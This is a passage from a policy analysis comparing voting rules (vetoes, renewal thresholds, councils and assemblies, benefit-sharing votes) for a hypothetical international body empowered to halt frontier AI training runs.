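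One solution would be to change the rule after a fixed period. For the first 120 days, an order would stand unless the members overturned it under the seabed rule. After that, it would lapse unless 20 states voted to renew it. The halt in Vote A would continue with 24 votes, while the one in Vote B would end after 120 days.

If the United States or China refused to join without a veto, the treaty could give each of them a veto over renewal only. Either country could still face a four-month halt it had opposed, but not an indefinite one. Four months would give experts time to examine a suspicious training method, and accepting that risk is a much smaller concession than accepting a permanent halt by majority vote. It might still be too much for a government that rejects any international authority over its companies.

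This arrangement would give the officials a great deal of power. MIRI admits that leaders may hesitate to delegate so much to technical experts, but adds that the experts may not trust politicians to settle technical questions. Its drafts go further for some smaller runs: if monitoring of a declared run reveals worrying abilities, technical staff can pause it until they consider it safe, with no 30-day limit. A council would be more likely to accept open-ended powers over a mid-sized run than over all frontier training.

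### A small council and a universal assembly

Another combination would leave urgent decisions to the two frontier states but make them accountable to an assembly of all 30. If the assembly could overturn a decision by a two-thirds vote, the 20 opponents in Vote B would have exactly enough votes to end the halt. The frontier states would need to win over only one of them to keep the halt in place, and would probably have the resources to do so.

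The assembly would be much less useful in Vote A. One frontier state would block the halt in the council, so the assembly would have no decision to overturn, even though 24 of its 30 members wanted a halt. It could demand that the objecting state publish its reasons and its companies' test results, which might embarrass that state into changing its position. To do more, the assembly would need the power to order a halt itself when the council was deadlocked, and the frontier states would then no longer have a veto.

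Electing part of the council would probably give states without frontier AI developers more influence than reviewing its decisions later, especially if the elected members could outvote the rest, as they can on the International Atomic Energy Agency's board.

### Wider votes on benefits than on emergencies

The frontier states might share decisions about money and access more easily than decisions about training. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar division for international AI summits. A core group of leading AI countries would discuss the most advanced systems, and a wider group would discuss how AI can serve the public. A country could qualify for the core group through its AI capabilities, its authority over leading developers, its experts or its regulations, so the group could include more than the United States and China.

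Under this plan, the core group would also choose the summit hosts and run the steering committee. That may be acceptable for a series of meetings, but in a body that could halt training, the excluded states would discuss how to share whatever the core group had allowed.

A binding vote on benefits would be worth more, because it could change the result of Vote B. The 20 opponents fear losing access to AI. If guaranteed access to existing models persuaded ten of them to switch, the halt would have the 20 votes it needs under either two-thirds rule. Under chamber voting, at least one of the ten would have to be a supplier or host, because the four opposed members of that group could otherwise block the halt. The halt might therefore fail under that rule even if a fund that paid only poor countries persuaded ten governments to support it.

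Benefits and emergencies also become harder to separate as a halt continues. Stopping a suspicious run for a month would have little effect on a hospital in Nigeria. Stopping all larger runs for five years may determine which medical tools that hospital ever gets, so Nigeria has a stronger claim to vote on renewing the halt than on starting it. Members would need to agree on the terms of access before an emergency, because officials who had to stop a run that week could not wait for 30 governments to negotiate.
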